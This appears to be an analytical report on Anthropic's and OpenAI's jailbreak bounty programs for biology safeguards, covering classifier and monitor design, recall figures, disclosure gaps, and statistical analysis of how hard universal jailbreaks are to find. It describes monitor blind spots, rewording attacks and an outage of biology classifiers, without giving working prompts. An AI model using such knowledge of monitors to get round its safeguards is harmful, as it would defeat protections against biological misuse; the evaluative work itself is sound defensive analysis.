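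Anthropic estimates that participants spent 1,736 hours testing the newest system, less than half of the 4,720 hours spent on the first private test. For the newest system it again counted blocks of active time, but these were only five minutes long, so the true figure may be higher. Participants averaged about 114 queries an hour, so many were probably using scripts.

At the top reward then on offer, about $25,000, the participant who needed 100 hours to beat the exchange classifier earned around $250 an hour, about half the $520 in Anthropic's example.

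### What the continuing program has found

According to its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic now runs a separate bounty before deploying significant changes to its classifiers. The continuing program had averaged more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025, and Anthropic can train its classifiers on their attempts as well as on the jailbreaks they report. The Risk Report gives the maximum reward as $45,000, but the program's help page still listed $35,000 in March, perhaps because nobody had updated it. At the $45,000 maximum, a researcher who spent 87 hours on a universal jailbreak would earn about $520 an hour.

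Anthropic knew of no publicly known universal jailbreak for its protected models between May 2025 and February 2026, a far better result than it had forecast. Its contractors had also found none for sale or in private forums, but the company admitted that they might have failed to get into the places where people trade jailbreaks.

Bounty participants and outside testers had privately reported several jailbreaks. Anthropic had fixed all except the most recent, but the jailbreaks "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". Anthropic does not say how many jailbreaks there were or how many days the repairs took, so outsiders cannot check whether it stayed within its one-to-ten-day timeframe. Until it fixes a reported jailbreak, it relies on the finder keeping it secret and on nobody else discovering the same method. However, Anthropic observed that many of the jailbreaks exploited overlapping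 weaknesses, so repairing one may also stop others that nobody has reported.

By then Anthropic had also cut back its offline monitoring, in which slower, more powerful classifiers search past conversations for jailbreaks. It had not found the results useful enough to act on. Anthropic's help page still lists testing its monitoring as one purpose of the bounty. With less monitoring, the company depends more on people reporting the jailbreaks they find.

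Anthropic has since used a similar design against cyberattacks. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, describes Claude Opus 5's cyber safeguards as a probe that screens all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a classifier. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic calls breaking its cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That judgement does not cover the biology classifiers, which look for different content.

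A classifier can't block anything when it isn't running. While Anthropic was developing the newer systems, bugs in the surrounding software again created working jailbreaks, and Cunningham and colleagues concluded that security requires reliable infrastructure. By February 2026, Anthropic was regularly sending identical test prompts to its own platform and to the Amazon and Google clouds that also sell Claude, to confirm that all three blocked the same content.

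These checks evidently missed a large gap. Anthropic's next Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, disclosed that its biological classifiers had not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Bounty participants could hardly have found this, because Anthropic gives them a version of the model with the classifiers switched on.

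## What is known of OpenAI's bounties

OpenAI has published a lot about the safeguards its bounty participants attack and very little about how well the participants did. Most of the detail on the safeguards comes from its system cards, the safety reports it releases with major models.

### The layers that participants attack

OpenAI opened applications for its first biology bounty on 17 July 2025, the same day it published the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which describes the safeguards the bounty would test. The company sorts biological content into three categories. "Weaponization" means help that has hardly any legitimate use. "High-risk dual use" covers any substantial help with designing, modifying, growing or deploying a self-replicating agent, even if the user wants to make a vaccine. "Low-risk dual use" covers general scientific explanations. OpenAI trained the model to refuse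 every weaponization request and never to give detailed, practical help on dual-use topics.

Two monitors back up this training. A fast classifier decides whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model determines the answer's category and whether the user may see it. The classifier runs on all of ChatGPT agent's traffic, including the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answer. Biology content that the classifier misses never reaches the reasoning model, so OpenAI set the classifier to catch at least 95% of all biology content and accepted many false alarms.

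In the last layer, OpenAI scans conversations for signs of misuse, reviews them with help from biothreat experts, bans offenders' accounts and tries to stop them from returning under other names. To test this, it ran two days of its own red teamers' traffic through the enforcement process. The process queued all the active red teamers for high-risk human review, and staff banned their accounts.

The bounty probably tests account enforcement less than any other safeguard. OpenAI estimates that someone trying to cause harm would have to probe the model for weeks or months without losing the account. A bounty participant attacks with permission and presumably keeps access after hundreds of blocked prompts, although OpenAI's announcements don't mention any exemption from bans. For GPT-5, OpenAI added a rule that a winning prompt must not trigger moderation, which restores a little of the pressure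 on a real attacker.

In July 2026 OpenAI added activation classifiers to Sol and Terra, two of the three sizes of GPT-5.6 (the third is Luna), according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). These classifiers read the model's internal activity as it writes, much like Anthropic's probe. If the activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text the user sees while a separate check decides whether to block it or continue. OpenAI uses the classifiers for higher-risk cases and has to train them separately for each model. It also described a wider range of responses to suspicious accounts, from extra monitoring and stricter blocking to a ban.

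OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same stack, plus a stricter setting for biology that OpenAI can switch on in high-risk situations. In this setting, Astra declines a wider set of dual-use requests.

### How well each layer works

OpenAI measures its monitors mainly by recall, the share of dangerous content they catch, and sometimes by precision, the share of flagged content that is dangerous. For ChatGPT agent, the fast classifier had a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%. The reasoning monitor had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of about two thirds. These results come from different tests. The reasoning monitor was tested on borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, so it would probably do better on ordinary traffic.

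For GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested the whole monitoring system on a set of difficult cases and reported a recall of 94.8% for biology. On prompts alone the figure was 87.7%, and on answers alone 89.7%. Suppose the system catches a case whenever it flags either the prompt or the answer. If the misses were independent, it would overlook

0.123 × 0.103 ≈ 1.3%

of cases. It overlooked 5.2%, four times as many, which suggests that cases with hard-to-recognise prompts often have hard-to-recognise answers too. OpenAI does not explain how it calculated the overall figure, so this is only a rough check.

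The next table shows how the models did without monitors. The first three rows come from OpenAI's biology refusal tests, and the last two from a fixed set of machine-written jailbreaks.

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe biology prompts handled safely | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use biology prompts handled safely | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless biology prompts not refused | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |
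| Jailbreaks resisted, high-risk biology | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Jailbreaks resisted, severe biology | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |

The bottom rows exaggerate the improvement, because OpenAI built the jailbreak set from attacks designed to beat its earlier models. However, OpenAI took half of the attacks from an attacker it had not used in Astra's training, so memorisation can't explain all of the improvement. Still, attackers could overcome the training of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 fairly easily, and the monitors had to provide most of the protection. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that sustained expert jailbreaking before release also made the model itself fail, but that the reasoning monitor identified the serious attacks, and the launch version blocked all those that OpenAI had verified.

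SecureBio, an outside tester, got less favorable results. It tested versions of the models with safeguards switched on, using requests it thought a model should refuse. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of these and Astra 82.9%, while the share of harmless requests they allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. These figures can't be compared directly with the 94.8% recall, because SecureBio chose its own requests and OpenAI's test follows OpenAI's definition of what is dangerous. SecureBio also found that the answers GPT-5.6 Sol did give varied a lot in how risky they were.

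The ChatGPT agent figures are now mainly of historical interest. The GPT-5.6 recall figures matter more for the bounty, because GPT-5.6 is the only model OpenAI has publicly named as in scope since late July 2026. In September OpenAI gave the smaller GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, the same safeguards. Astra's refusal scores are newer, but they too predate GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What OpenAI has said about results

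OpenAI's four bounty announcements do not disclose how many people took part, how long they worked, whether anyone cleared the challenge, how much OpenAI paid or what it changed afterwards. The July 2026 announcement came almost a year after the first round began, so it could have reported on both 2025 rounds, but it covers only the new scope, the new reward and how to apply. A short section of the GPT-5.5 system card gives the bounty's purpose (to learn whether a universal jailbreak exists and fix it quickly) but no results from earlier rounds.

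The lack of published results is not evidence of whether the safeguards held. OpenAI put all findings under the NDA before testing began in each of the first three rounds, so the public record would look the same if ten people had won or if nobody had seriously tried.

OpenAI doubled the prize for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 shortly before testing closed. This may mean that nobody had won it yet, since raising a prize already won would make little sense. But if OpenAI had also stopped limiting the prize to the first success, it could equally have paid one winner and wanted more jailbreaks. It may also have applied the GPT-5.6 reward to both models for simplicity.

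OpenAI says its rapid remediation team checks that a reported jailbreak can be reproduced, confirms that the monitors missed it, patches them, updates the tests and decides whether the model needs retraining. The team also handles jailbreaks found through social media monitoring and in ordinary traffic. OpenAI commits to handling every universal jailbreak this way, but it has not published a case from the bounty or a typical repair time.

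The bounty also supports OpenAI's decision to release its models. In the ChatGPT agent card, the company acknowledges that someone might discover a universal jailbreak after release. It considers this risk acceptable because such jailbreaks are hard to find, people who look for them may be banned, and it expects the bounty and the remediation team to deal with those that surface. Outsiders can use results from other tests to partly check how hard jailbreaks are to find, but they cannot check whether the bounty works.

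It is unclear what a win would demonstrate. In its announcements for the first three rounds, OpenAI asks for one universal jailbreaking *prompt*, but its system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.5 describe solving the challenges with a single jailbreak *strategy*. A strategy could allow some rewording from one question to the next, as Anthropic's rules do. The difference may just be loose drafting, but if OpenAI publishes a count of universal jailbreaks, readers will need to know which test it applied.

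### From separate rounds to a standing program

In March 2026, OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Help Net Security that it ran biorisk campaigns "periodically". Four months later it had a standing program. OpenAI attributes the change to its ongoing effort to strengthen safeguards for advanced biology, but that can't explain the new format, because it gave the same reason for the 2025 rounds. NDTV reported that the company wants to find and fix vulnerabilities continuously, before anyone exploits them. This is plausible, although OpenAI's announcement does not mention it.

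The release schedule suggests a more practical motive. OpenAI named GPT-5 in its September 2025 round and GPT-5.5 in its next one, in April 2026. In between it released GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, which no bounty announcement covered. GPT-5.6 then came out before testing on GPT-5.5 had finished. OpenAI could hardly run a separate three-month contest, with its own applications and vetting, for each model when it released a new one every couple of months. Under the new program, people who had applied for the GPT-5.5 round did not have to apply again.

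OpenAI has not explained why it dropped chemistry from the bounty in April 2026, and its safeguards still cover both chemistry and biology. One possible explanation is that the change brought the bounty closer to the threat model behind the ChatGPT agent safeguards, which was already about biology. That threat model had two main pathways, in which the AI model helps either novices or experts to produce known biological threats, and OpenAI worked out the detailed steps for a respiratory virus. Judging by the announcements, OpenAI no longer pays outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks in chemistry.

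The restriction to Codex Desktop is harder to explain. OpenAI may have wanted people to attack GPT-5.5 in a product where it works with files and tools, or it may have found one application easier to manage. The July announcement for GPT-5.6 includes no such limit, so the restriction may have applied to only one round.

### Disclosure compared item by item

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active in the first private test; 339 counted in the open challenge; more than 100 active a month since May 2025 | No figures in its announcements |
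| Hours of work | 4,720 in the first test, 3,700 in the open challenge, 1,736 on its newest published system | No figures in its announcements |
| Successful attacks | Counts for the first two tests and for four versions of its safeguards; no total for the continuing program | No figures in its announcements |
| Payments | $95,000 and $55,000 for the first two tests | Rewards on offer, not amounts paid |
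| Version attacked | Results tied to particular classifier designs | Names of models and products |
| Grading | Method, pass marks and instructions to the grader | Number of questions in three rounds, and the single-prompt rule |
| Repairs | All but the latest known jailbreak fixed by February 2026, more slowly than hoped; no repair times | A general procedure |
| Safeguard accuracy | Block rates on stored attacks and the share of real traffic refused | Recall and refusal scores on test sets; some precision figures |

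Anthropic has disclosed far more than OpenAI about its bounties, though much less about its continuing program than about the bounties it has finished analysing. OpenAI's disclosures come closest to Anthropic's on the accuracy of the safeguards (last row).

### What secrecy protects

There is a strong case for keeping working jailbreaks secret, even after the flaws they exploit are fixed. The target questions are also sensitive, because they show which steps OpenAI thinks an attacker would find hardest. OpenAI withheld three threat scenarios from the Astra card as information hazards, though it showed them to selected outside experts. It also keeps a fuller internal version of its safeguards report because some of the details could help attackers.

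None of this applies to the number of people who took part, the hours they spent or the version of the safeguards they attacked. The best argument for withholding those details is that they could help attackers. If OpenAI announced that someone had broken GPT-5.6's safeguards in 30 hours, an attacker would learn that it could be done and roughly how much work it took. The danger is real while the vulnerability remains open, but OpenAI could publish the details after fixing it or retiring the model.

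OpenAI has published similar figures about other tests. For ChatGPT agent, it disclosed that 16 expert testers made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded its internal risk thresholds, and that the research organisation FAR.AI spent 40 hours attacking the system. In April 2026 it reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak against GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI published this on the day it announced the model's bounty, even though a configuration problem had kept the institute from checking the final repair. It is hard to see why similar figures about a biology bounty would be too dangerous to publish months after the round had ended.

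Companies have other reasons not to publish results. Anthropic's table of 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in one system makes that system look worse than a competitor's with no published results. Small counts are also easy to misread, and a company might reasonably fear headlines about a single successful attack that it had already dealt with. OpenAI has not given any of these reasons, so they are guesses.

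Publishing the figures would help people outside the company more than it would help attackers. If nobody cleared the challenge after 5,000 hours, that would be good evidence for the safeguards, but the same result after 50 hours would be very weak evidence. The version matters because OpenAI keeps changing its safeguards after release, so an attack that failed in April may be little guide to how the system performs in July. The model's name can also be ambiguous. OpenAI gave its High rating to gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, but the bounty named only "GPT-5".

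Participants in the first three rounds can't fill these gaps themselves, because of their NDA.

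## What the results say about the strength of the safeguards

Anthropic relied partly on its bounty results when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy required it to show that the model's protections met the ASL-3 standard, and it argued that they did in its ASL-3 report. Anthropic did not think anyone could confidently quantify the risk of an AI-assisted chemical or biological attack, so it interpreted the standard mostly in qualitative terms. The report still ended with a numerical forecast, which outsiders can compare with the evidence.

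### From four claims to a forecast

Anthropic assumed that a would-be attacker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, and wants the kind of weapon its classifiers cover. On that basis it made four main claims:

- Universal jailbreaks for the protected model are hard to find.
- The jailbreaks that people do find make the model's answers worse.
- Anthropic will notice if a jailbreak becomes public, because of its bounty, its threat-intelligence contractors and its own red teaming.
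- It can probably repair a public jailbreak quickly.

It concluded that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would generally be available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less". It also predicted that the classifiers would improve with each repair, because Sharma and colleagues had found that training against some kinds of jailbreak also helped against kinds that were not in the training data.

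Anthropic did not estimate how many jailbreaks would become public in a year or how long each would stay open, so the number it forecast is a judgement based on the four claims. The words "highly effective" also make the forecast hard to refute. They exclude jailbreaks that badly degrade the answers, and Anthropic admitted that it is often unclear whether the degradation is small enough for a jailbreak to qualify.

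### How hard universal jailbreaks are to find

Most of the evidence for this claim came from the first private test and the open challenge. Anthropic warned against applying either result directly to Claude Opus 4, because it had deployed different classifiers and real attackers would ask different questions. Few models had classifiers at the time, so attackers had little practice against them and would probably adapt. Anthropic expected defenders to adapt too, and did not predict which side would gain more.

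The numbers themselves also support less than they seem to. Setting aside the deployment fault, nobody in the private test found a universal jailbreak. Suppose each of the 183 active participants had the same chance p of finding one. The chance that all of them would fail is

(1 − p)¹⁸³,

which drops to 5% when p is about 1.6%. (Statisticians use a shortcut, the "rule of three", which gives almost the same answer: 3 / 183 = 1.64%.) So the test makes a success rate above 1.6% unlikely, for people like these, with as much time as they chose to spend, attacking a prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic.

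A ceiling of 1.6% is not very low. If 1,000 similar people tried, up to 16 might succeed, and any one of them could publish the method. A low average also doesn't rule out a small group of exceptional attackers. If one person in 100 could break the system almost every time, a random group of 183 would have a 16% chance of including none of them.

Real attackers also differ from the participants, so the 1.6% doesn't describe how a novice or a well-funded group would do. Anthropic chose people partly for their experience and ethics, and a novice with a grudge would probably do worse than they did. A well-funded group could do better, because it could work for a year, hire specialists and keep trying after a bounty hunter would have given up for lack of pay.

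The open challenge produced one universal jailbreak among 339 people and the private test produced none, but both results put almost the same ceiling on the success rate. For the open challenge, the ceiling is about 1.4%, using the same 5% cut-off. If the true rate in both tests had been one in 339, the private test would still have had a 58% chance of finding no universal jailbreak. The two results are compatible by this measure, but the tests differed in too many ways to show that the two sets of classifiers were equally strong.

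### People, hours, queries and reports

Counting hours of work instead of people changes the comparison. The 339 people in the open challenge found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, the 4,720 hours of the private test would have produced 1.3 on average, with a 28% chance of none. Counting people gave a 58% chance of none. Both calculations are valid, but each assumes that its units are interchangeable. Counting people gives someone who sent 15 queries the same weight as someone who worked for 100 hours. If we count hours, the first hour of ten beginners is equal to the last ten hours of an expert, even though every winner of the open challenge needed at least 33 hours.

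Queries are easy to count exactly, but a participant with a script can send thousands with little thought. People file reports when they expect to be paid, so a change to the rewards can change the number of reports even if the safeguards stay the same.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues use vulnerabilities per thousand queries as their main measure because their campaigns differed greatly in size and they rightly expected the other measures to depend much more on the amount of testing. They also report that the newest system had the longest minimum discovery time, 30 hours. But participants found only one high-risk vulnerability in that system, so its minimum is a single time, while the minimum for the separate classifiers is the shortest of 13. If all 21 discovery times in the four campaigns had come from the same distribution, the newest system would still have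 had the longest minimum about 62% of the time.

The rate per query is a better measure, but the counts are small. Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers and one in 198,000 against the newest system. The newest system received 22.2% of the combined queries. If the two were equally strong, each of the 14 vulnerabilities would have had a 22.2% chance of turning up there. The chance of one or none turning up there is

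0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.030 + 0.119 = 0.149.

Chance alone would produce a drop at least this large about 15% of the time. The best estimate is that the newest system is 3.7 times stronger per query, but the 95% interval for its vulnerability rate runs from less than a hundredth of the old system's rate to 1.8 times that rate.

The result depended heavily on one participant's persistence. If the participant who found the one vulnerability had given up after 29 hours, all 13 remaining vulnerabilities would have been in the separate classifiers. The probability of that is 0.778¹³, or just under 4%, so the improvement would have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Doubling the campaign and finding two vulnerabilities would have put the probability at almost exactly 5%.

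The evidence that the redesigns helped as a group is better. The three later systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and chance would produce a gap that large from the first system about 4.5% of the time. However, a reader could try several such groupings after seeing the data, and Anthropic changed the rewards and questions between campaigns. The calculations also treat each vulnerability as a separate event. If one talented participant found several of the 13, the evidence for any improvement is weaker than these percentages suggest.

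### How much a jailbreak degrades the answers

Anthropic bases its claim that jailbreaks make answers worse partly on scores from the open challenge. Across the eight questions combined, passing answers contained about 69% of the detail of unprotected ones. But participants stopped once they had passed, so 69% is closer to a minimum than to a measure of what their methods could achieve. The accuracy tests on Claude Opus 4 are more direct, but the two attacks reduced the model's accuracy by such different amounts that the loss from one jailbreak is a poor guide to the loss from another.

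Anthropic also tested a jailbreak in an uplift trial that it described as preliminary. It recruited 24 novices with a background in science or engineering but no experience in biology, and gave them up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search tools, eight had a model with no safeguards, and eight had a protected model and a tool that applied an expert red teamer's jailbreak for them. People with extensive biosecurity experience graded the plans against a rubric.

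The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both other groups. Anthropic found no statistically significant difference between the group with the jailbreak and the group with internet search, and concluded that this jailbreak badly degraded the model. It added that nobody should assume the same of all jailbreaks.

The most solid result is the gap between the unprotected model and the jailbroken one, because it was large enough to show up even in such a small trial. Anthropic had also set out to test this gap. One slight complication is that the jailbreak group had trouble getting access at first, so Anthropic gave them three days, while the other participants had two. The extra day should have helped them, which makes their poor result more convincing, but some of them may have lost working time or patience. Anthropic confirmed that the tool could get virology answers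 out of the model.

The trial is much weaker evidence that the jailbreak gave no help. With eight people per group, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.5 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread within a group). With a difference that large, the typical member of the better group outscores 93% of the other group. The trial would have missed a difference of one standard deviation more than half the time. Even if the two averages had been identical, the 95% interval for the difference would have extended about 1.1 standard deviations in either direction. A jailbreak that gave novices moderate help could easily have produced this result.

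Participants wrote plans but did no laboratory work, so the trial did not measure whether anyone could have carried the plans out. Anthropic also gave them the jailbreak, so the trial tested the quality of the answers but not the difficulty of finding a jailbreak. A real novice would have to find a jailbreak and carry out the plan.

The classifiers blocked 100% of the prompts or answers from an internal trial of this kind. That is a good sign that they cover the right subject, but if the participants asked openly, it is little evidence that the classifiers would block disguised questions.

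### A project with many steps

Sharma and colleagues used a simple probability model to show why partial answers might be of little use to an attacker. In it, the attacker must complete all N steps of a project. At each step, the attacker has a 95% chance of success with an answer as detailed as an unprotected AI model's, 50% with half the detail and 5% with less than that. The researchers assumed a 60% chance of a full answer at each step and a 40% chance of a half-detailed one, because the most successful participant in the private test got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions over all submissions.

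The 60% is the chance of getting a good answer, which is different from the chance of completing the step. Completing a step has a probability of

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77,

so the chance of finishing the project is 0.77ᴺ, compared with 0.95ᴺ for someone using an unprotected model. The last column below shows the chance of getting a full answer at every step, 0.6ᴺ.

| Steps | Finishes with unprotected model | Finishes with protected model | Reduction | Full answer at every step |
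|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 27% | 2.9 times | 7.8% |
| 10 | 60% | 7.3% | 8.2 times | 0.6% |
| 20 | 36% | 0.54% | 67 times | 0.004% |

Sharma and colleagues report a median reduction of about 100,000 times for 50 steps. They emphasise that the model is an illustration and that the 60% probably overstates what attackers could do, because it comes from their best participant, who had feedback and could exploit an imperfect grader.

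The reduction depends mainly on the assumption that each step is an independent draw. Jailbreak successes are not independent, since the same trick tends to work on similar questions, and a universal jailbreak by definition works on nearly all of them. Suppose instead that an attacker's method has a 60% chance of giving full answers for the whole project and otherwise gives half-detailed answers throughout. The chance of finishing 20 steps is then about 21%, roughly 40 times higher than in the table, and the safeguards lower the chance of success by a factor of only 1.7.

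Allowing attackers to try again has a similar effect. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a non-expert could probably recover from some errors by asking more questions. If the attacker gets one retry of each failed step, the chance of completing 20 steps rises to 34% with the protected model and 95% with the unprotected one, and the 67-fold reduction shrinks to less than threefold. This calculation overstates attackers' chances in one respect by assuming they can tell which step failed. A mistake early in a biological procedure might not show until much later, and by then the novice may not know what caused it.

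Participants in the private test also broke some questions far more easily than others, so an attacker might get excellent answers to 19 steps and nothing useful on the most important one. A safeguard that reliably protects a few critical steps could therefore be more useful than the model suggests, while one that protects only the easy steps could be almost useless.

The probability model also fits poorly with the uplift trial. It gives someone with very little information a 5% chance at each step, or about one in three million of finishing five steps. The attacker with the protected AI model has a 27% chance. Yet in the trial, novices with a jailbroken AI model did no better than novices with a search engine. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the trial scored written plans and the probability model describes finished projects. But nobody has calibrated the probability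 model's percentages against real people.

### Noticing and repairing a public jailbreak

Anthropic's forecast depends on how often universal jailbreaks become public and how long each remains usable. The time includes the days before Anthropic notices as well as the repair. If λ is the average number that become public per day and each one stays usable for D days, the share of days on which at least one is available is

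1 − e^(−λD).

This calculation allows for overlap between jailbreaks, unlike multiplying their number by their duration. If each one lasts ten days, Anthropic's range of 10–20% corresponds to about four to eight public jailbreaks a year.

One day in ten sounds like a 90% reduction in risk, but an attacker with a long project doesn't have to attack on a random day. The chance that a jailbreak is available at some point during a project of T days is

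1 − e^(−λ(T + D)).

For a 90-day project and jailbreaks that each last ten days, the chance that at least one is available during the project is 65% at the low end of the forecast and 89% at the high end. Faster repairs don't lower these figures if the share of days with a working jailbreak stays the same, because that implies more jailbreaks. With five-day repairs, the figures rise to 86% and 99%. An attacker who watches the right forums would probably have an opportunity to use a working jailbreak.

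Whether that chance is enough depends on whether novices need guidance throughout, as Anthropic assumes. Someone can ask dozens of questions in an afternoon and save the answers. But if they run into a problem in the laboratory three weeks later, they will have new questions, and Anthropic may have fixed the jailbreak by then. If the assumption is right, intermittent access is much less useful than permanent access, and the forecast is more reassuring than the percentages above.

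So far the forecast looks too pessimistic. Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreak for its protected models in roughly the first nine months. Even at the low end of the forecast with ten-day repairs, the probability of going that long without one would have been about 5.5%. Perhaps the safeguards were stronger than Anthropic expected, few people were looking, or those who succeeded took the bounty money and kept quiet. Anthropic's contractors could also have missed a public jailbreak. Anthropic repaired privately reported jailbreaks more slowly than it had hoped, which would matter more if public jailbreaks became common.

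The forecast does not cover failures of the system itself, which Anthropic expected to be rare. The biological classifiers' coverage of contractors' conversations had an 11-month gap. The gap affected a limited group of people and was not a public jailbreak, so it technically does not contradict the forecast, but it lasted far longer than any lapse Anthropic had planned for.

The forecast also excludes people who never use a jailbreak and instead piece together answers to harmless-looking questions. Anthropic considered this unlikely to work because it had designed the classifiers to block such attempts, but that intention isn't evidence that it succeeded. Participants in the private test did score points by rewording questions to look harmless, although their answers probably weren't very useful.

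### What a failed search and a successful one establish

A successful attack proves that one version of the system has a vulnerability, and that someone with a certain amount of skill and time can find it. It does not show how many other vulnerabilities there are or whether a novice could exploit this one. Once the developer fixes the vulnerability, the attack is mainly evidence about the kinds of mistakes the designers tend to make.

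How much we learn from a failed search depends on how likely it was to find a jailbreak if one existed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a practical universal jailbreak exists. If a search with a 90% chance of finding it fails, that probability falls to 9%. If the search had a 30% chance of finding it, the probability falls only to 41%. The companies do not know how likely their bounties were to find a jailbreak, and the number of hours spent searching is only a rough proxy.

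Bounty participants sent 569,000 queries to Anthropic's cascade without finding a universal jailbreak, but experts outside the program found some that the bounty had missed. The newest system has no known universal jailbreak, but that record is based on about a third as many queries. Better safeguards may well explain the record, and Anthropic wrote only that nobody had "yet" discovered one.

A failed search also stops being reliable evidence once the company changes the system. The private test's result of zero applies to a prototype that Anthropic never sold, and the classifiers from the open challenge have long been out of use. A modest search of the current version can be more informative about today's safeguards than a huge search of an old one.

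### Was the open challenge a failure?

Press coverage at the time emphasised the breach. The Decoder wrote that someone had bypassed "all the security mechanisms" within six days. Anthropic emphasised how much work the breach had taken. Sharma and colleagues stressed that the system had held for five of the seven days and that the challenge was easier than a real attack. By January 2026, Anthropic was describing its first classifiers as having come "close" to preventing universal jailbreaks. HackerOne, which ran the bounty, called winning "no small feat".

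The hours of work needed to break the safeguards are more useful evidence of their strength than the five days they lasted, which mostly follow from the hours. The fastest winner needed at least 33 hours, or almost seven hours a day over five days. A system that takes 33 hours to break will survive the first few days of any contest, however many people enter, unless someone works on it for most of each day.

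When Anthropic launched the challenge, it wrote that the classifiers might not stop every universal jailbreak, but that the ones that got through would take far more effort to find. The result, one universal jailbreak in a week, supports this. It would have been a failure if Anthropic had promised an unbreakable system, and some readers may have taken the phrase "thousands of hours of red teaming" in its announcement to mean that.

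The result is more worrying by the standard of the later forecast. If a universal jailbreak became public every seven days on average, one would be available on 13% of days with one-day repairs, 35% with three-day repairs and 76% with ten-day repairs. Of these, only one-day repairs would keep Anthropic within its forecast range. But participants spent 3,700 hours that week, the work of more than 90 full-time people, and so many people probably wouldn't keep attacking a single system all year. The winners also reported their methods to Anthropic instead of publishing them. The results suggest that the forecast depended on attackers being fewer than the challenge's participants or less likely to publish their methods, which has so far been true.

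The disagreement comes partly from people using "jailbreak" for breaks of very different seriousness. In June 2026, Schneier (2026) applied the word to a newer Claude model in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*. An alleged jailbreak also led to US export controls on that model. According to Willison (2026), the security expert Kate Moussouris confirmed that this alleged jailbreak amounted to asking the model to fix some code. Neither case is known to involve a universal biological jailbreak.

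After re-releasing the model, Anthropic proposed a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, with five levels from "informational" to "critical". It scores how much a jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. If a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the scoring stops there.

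Anthropic has not applied the scale to biology, and the scale can't simply be transferred, because it gives most weight to help for experts while the biology bounties are mainly about novices. Its categories still describe the open challenge better than a verdict of pass or fail. The winning universal jailbreak would score high for breadth, since it worked on all eight questions. It would score lower for ease of use, because every winner needed at least three hours to get through the last question, even after answering the other seven. It would score zero for availability, because the scale gives no points to a method that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. How much it would have added to existing tools is unknown, because Anthropic compared its answers only with those of an unprotected Claude, not with what a novice could find without one.

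## Open crowds compared with vetted expert teams

The cascade, the two-stage system that protected Claude Opus 4, provides the clearest comparison between a bounty and expert testers. Bounty participants sent it 569,000 queries, and nobody found a single method for getting answers to all eight questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, but needed substantial effort and automated tools.

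Cunningham and colleagues don't identify the experts or report how many jailbreaks they found, how long they took or how detailed the answers were. The acknowledgements thank the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system, so the experts probably came from one of those. It is also a little unclear what "universal" means here. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions. By that definition, the bounty's five high-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade would count too, since each got answers to at least six of the eight questions. But the footnote qualifies a sentence about getting answers to all eight, so the experts' methods presumably did better than that.

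A universal jailbreak can therefore exist even if a large bounty finds none. The experts' results also offer a rough way to estimate how often a bounty misses one. Suppose a bounty has a chance d of finding any particular universal jailbreak, and experts have found m of them. The chance that the bounty finds none of those is

(1 − d)ᵐ.

Cunningham and colleagues wrote "jailbreaks", so m, the number of universal jailbreaks that the experts found and the bounty missed, is at least two. If m is two, a bounty that catches half of all universal jailbreaks would miss both a quarter of the time, and the usual 5% cut-off excludes only detection rates above 78%. If m is ten, it excludes rates above 26%. Anthropic knows the real number and could use it in this calculation. The formula assumes that the misses are independent. If all the experts' jailbreaks depended on tools that no participant had,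 more participants of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

Cunningham and colleagues mention no expert success against the newest system, the probe and classifier that protected Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they also don't say whether any experts attacked it. Anthropic's best published bounty result may therefore lack the expert testing that changed how to interpret the cascade's result.

### Who does the testing

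An open crowd is large and varied. Nearly 14,000 people tried Anthropic's open challenge, though most gave up quickly. Screened bounty participants are fewer but more persistent, and they know how to attack a model. Neither group sees much of the system's internals.

Developers contract companies and research groups, such as FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs, to attack their systems. Specialists who are paid whether or not they succeed have a reason to keep going when success looks unlikely. Bounty hunters have an incentive to give up as safeguards get stronger, because their expected pay falls.

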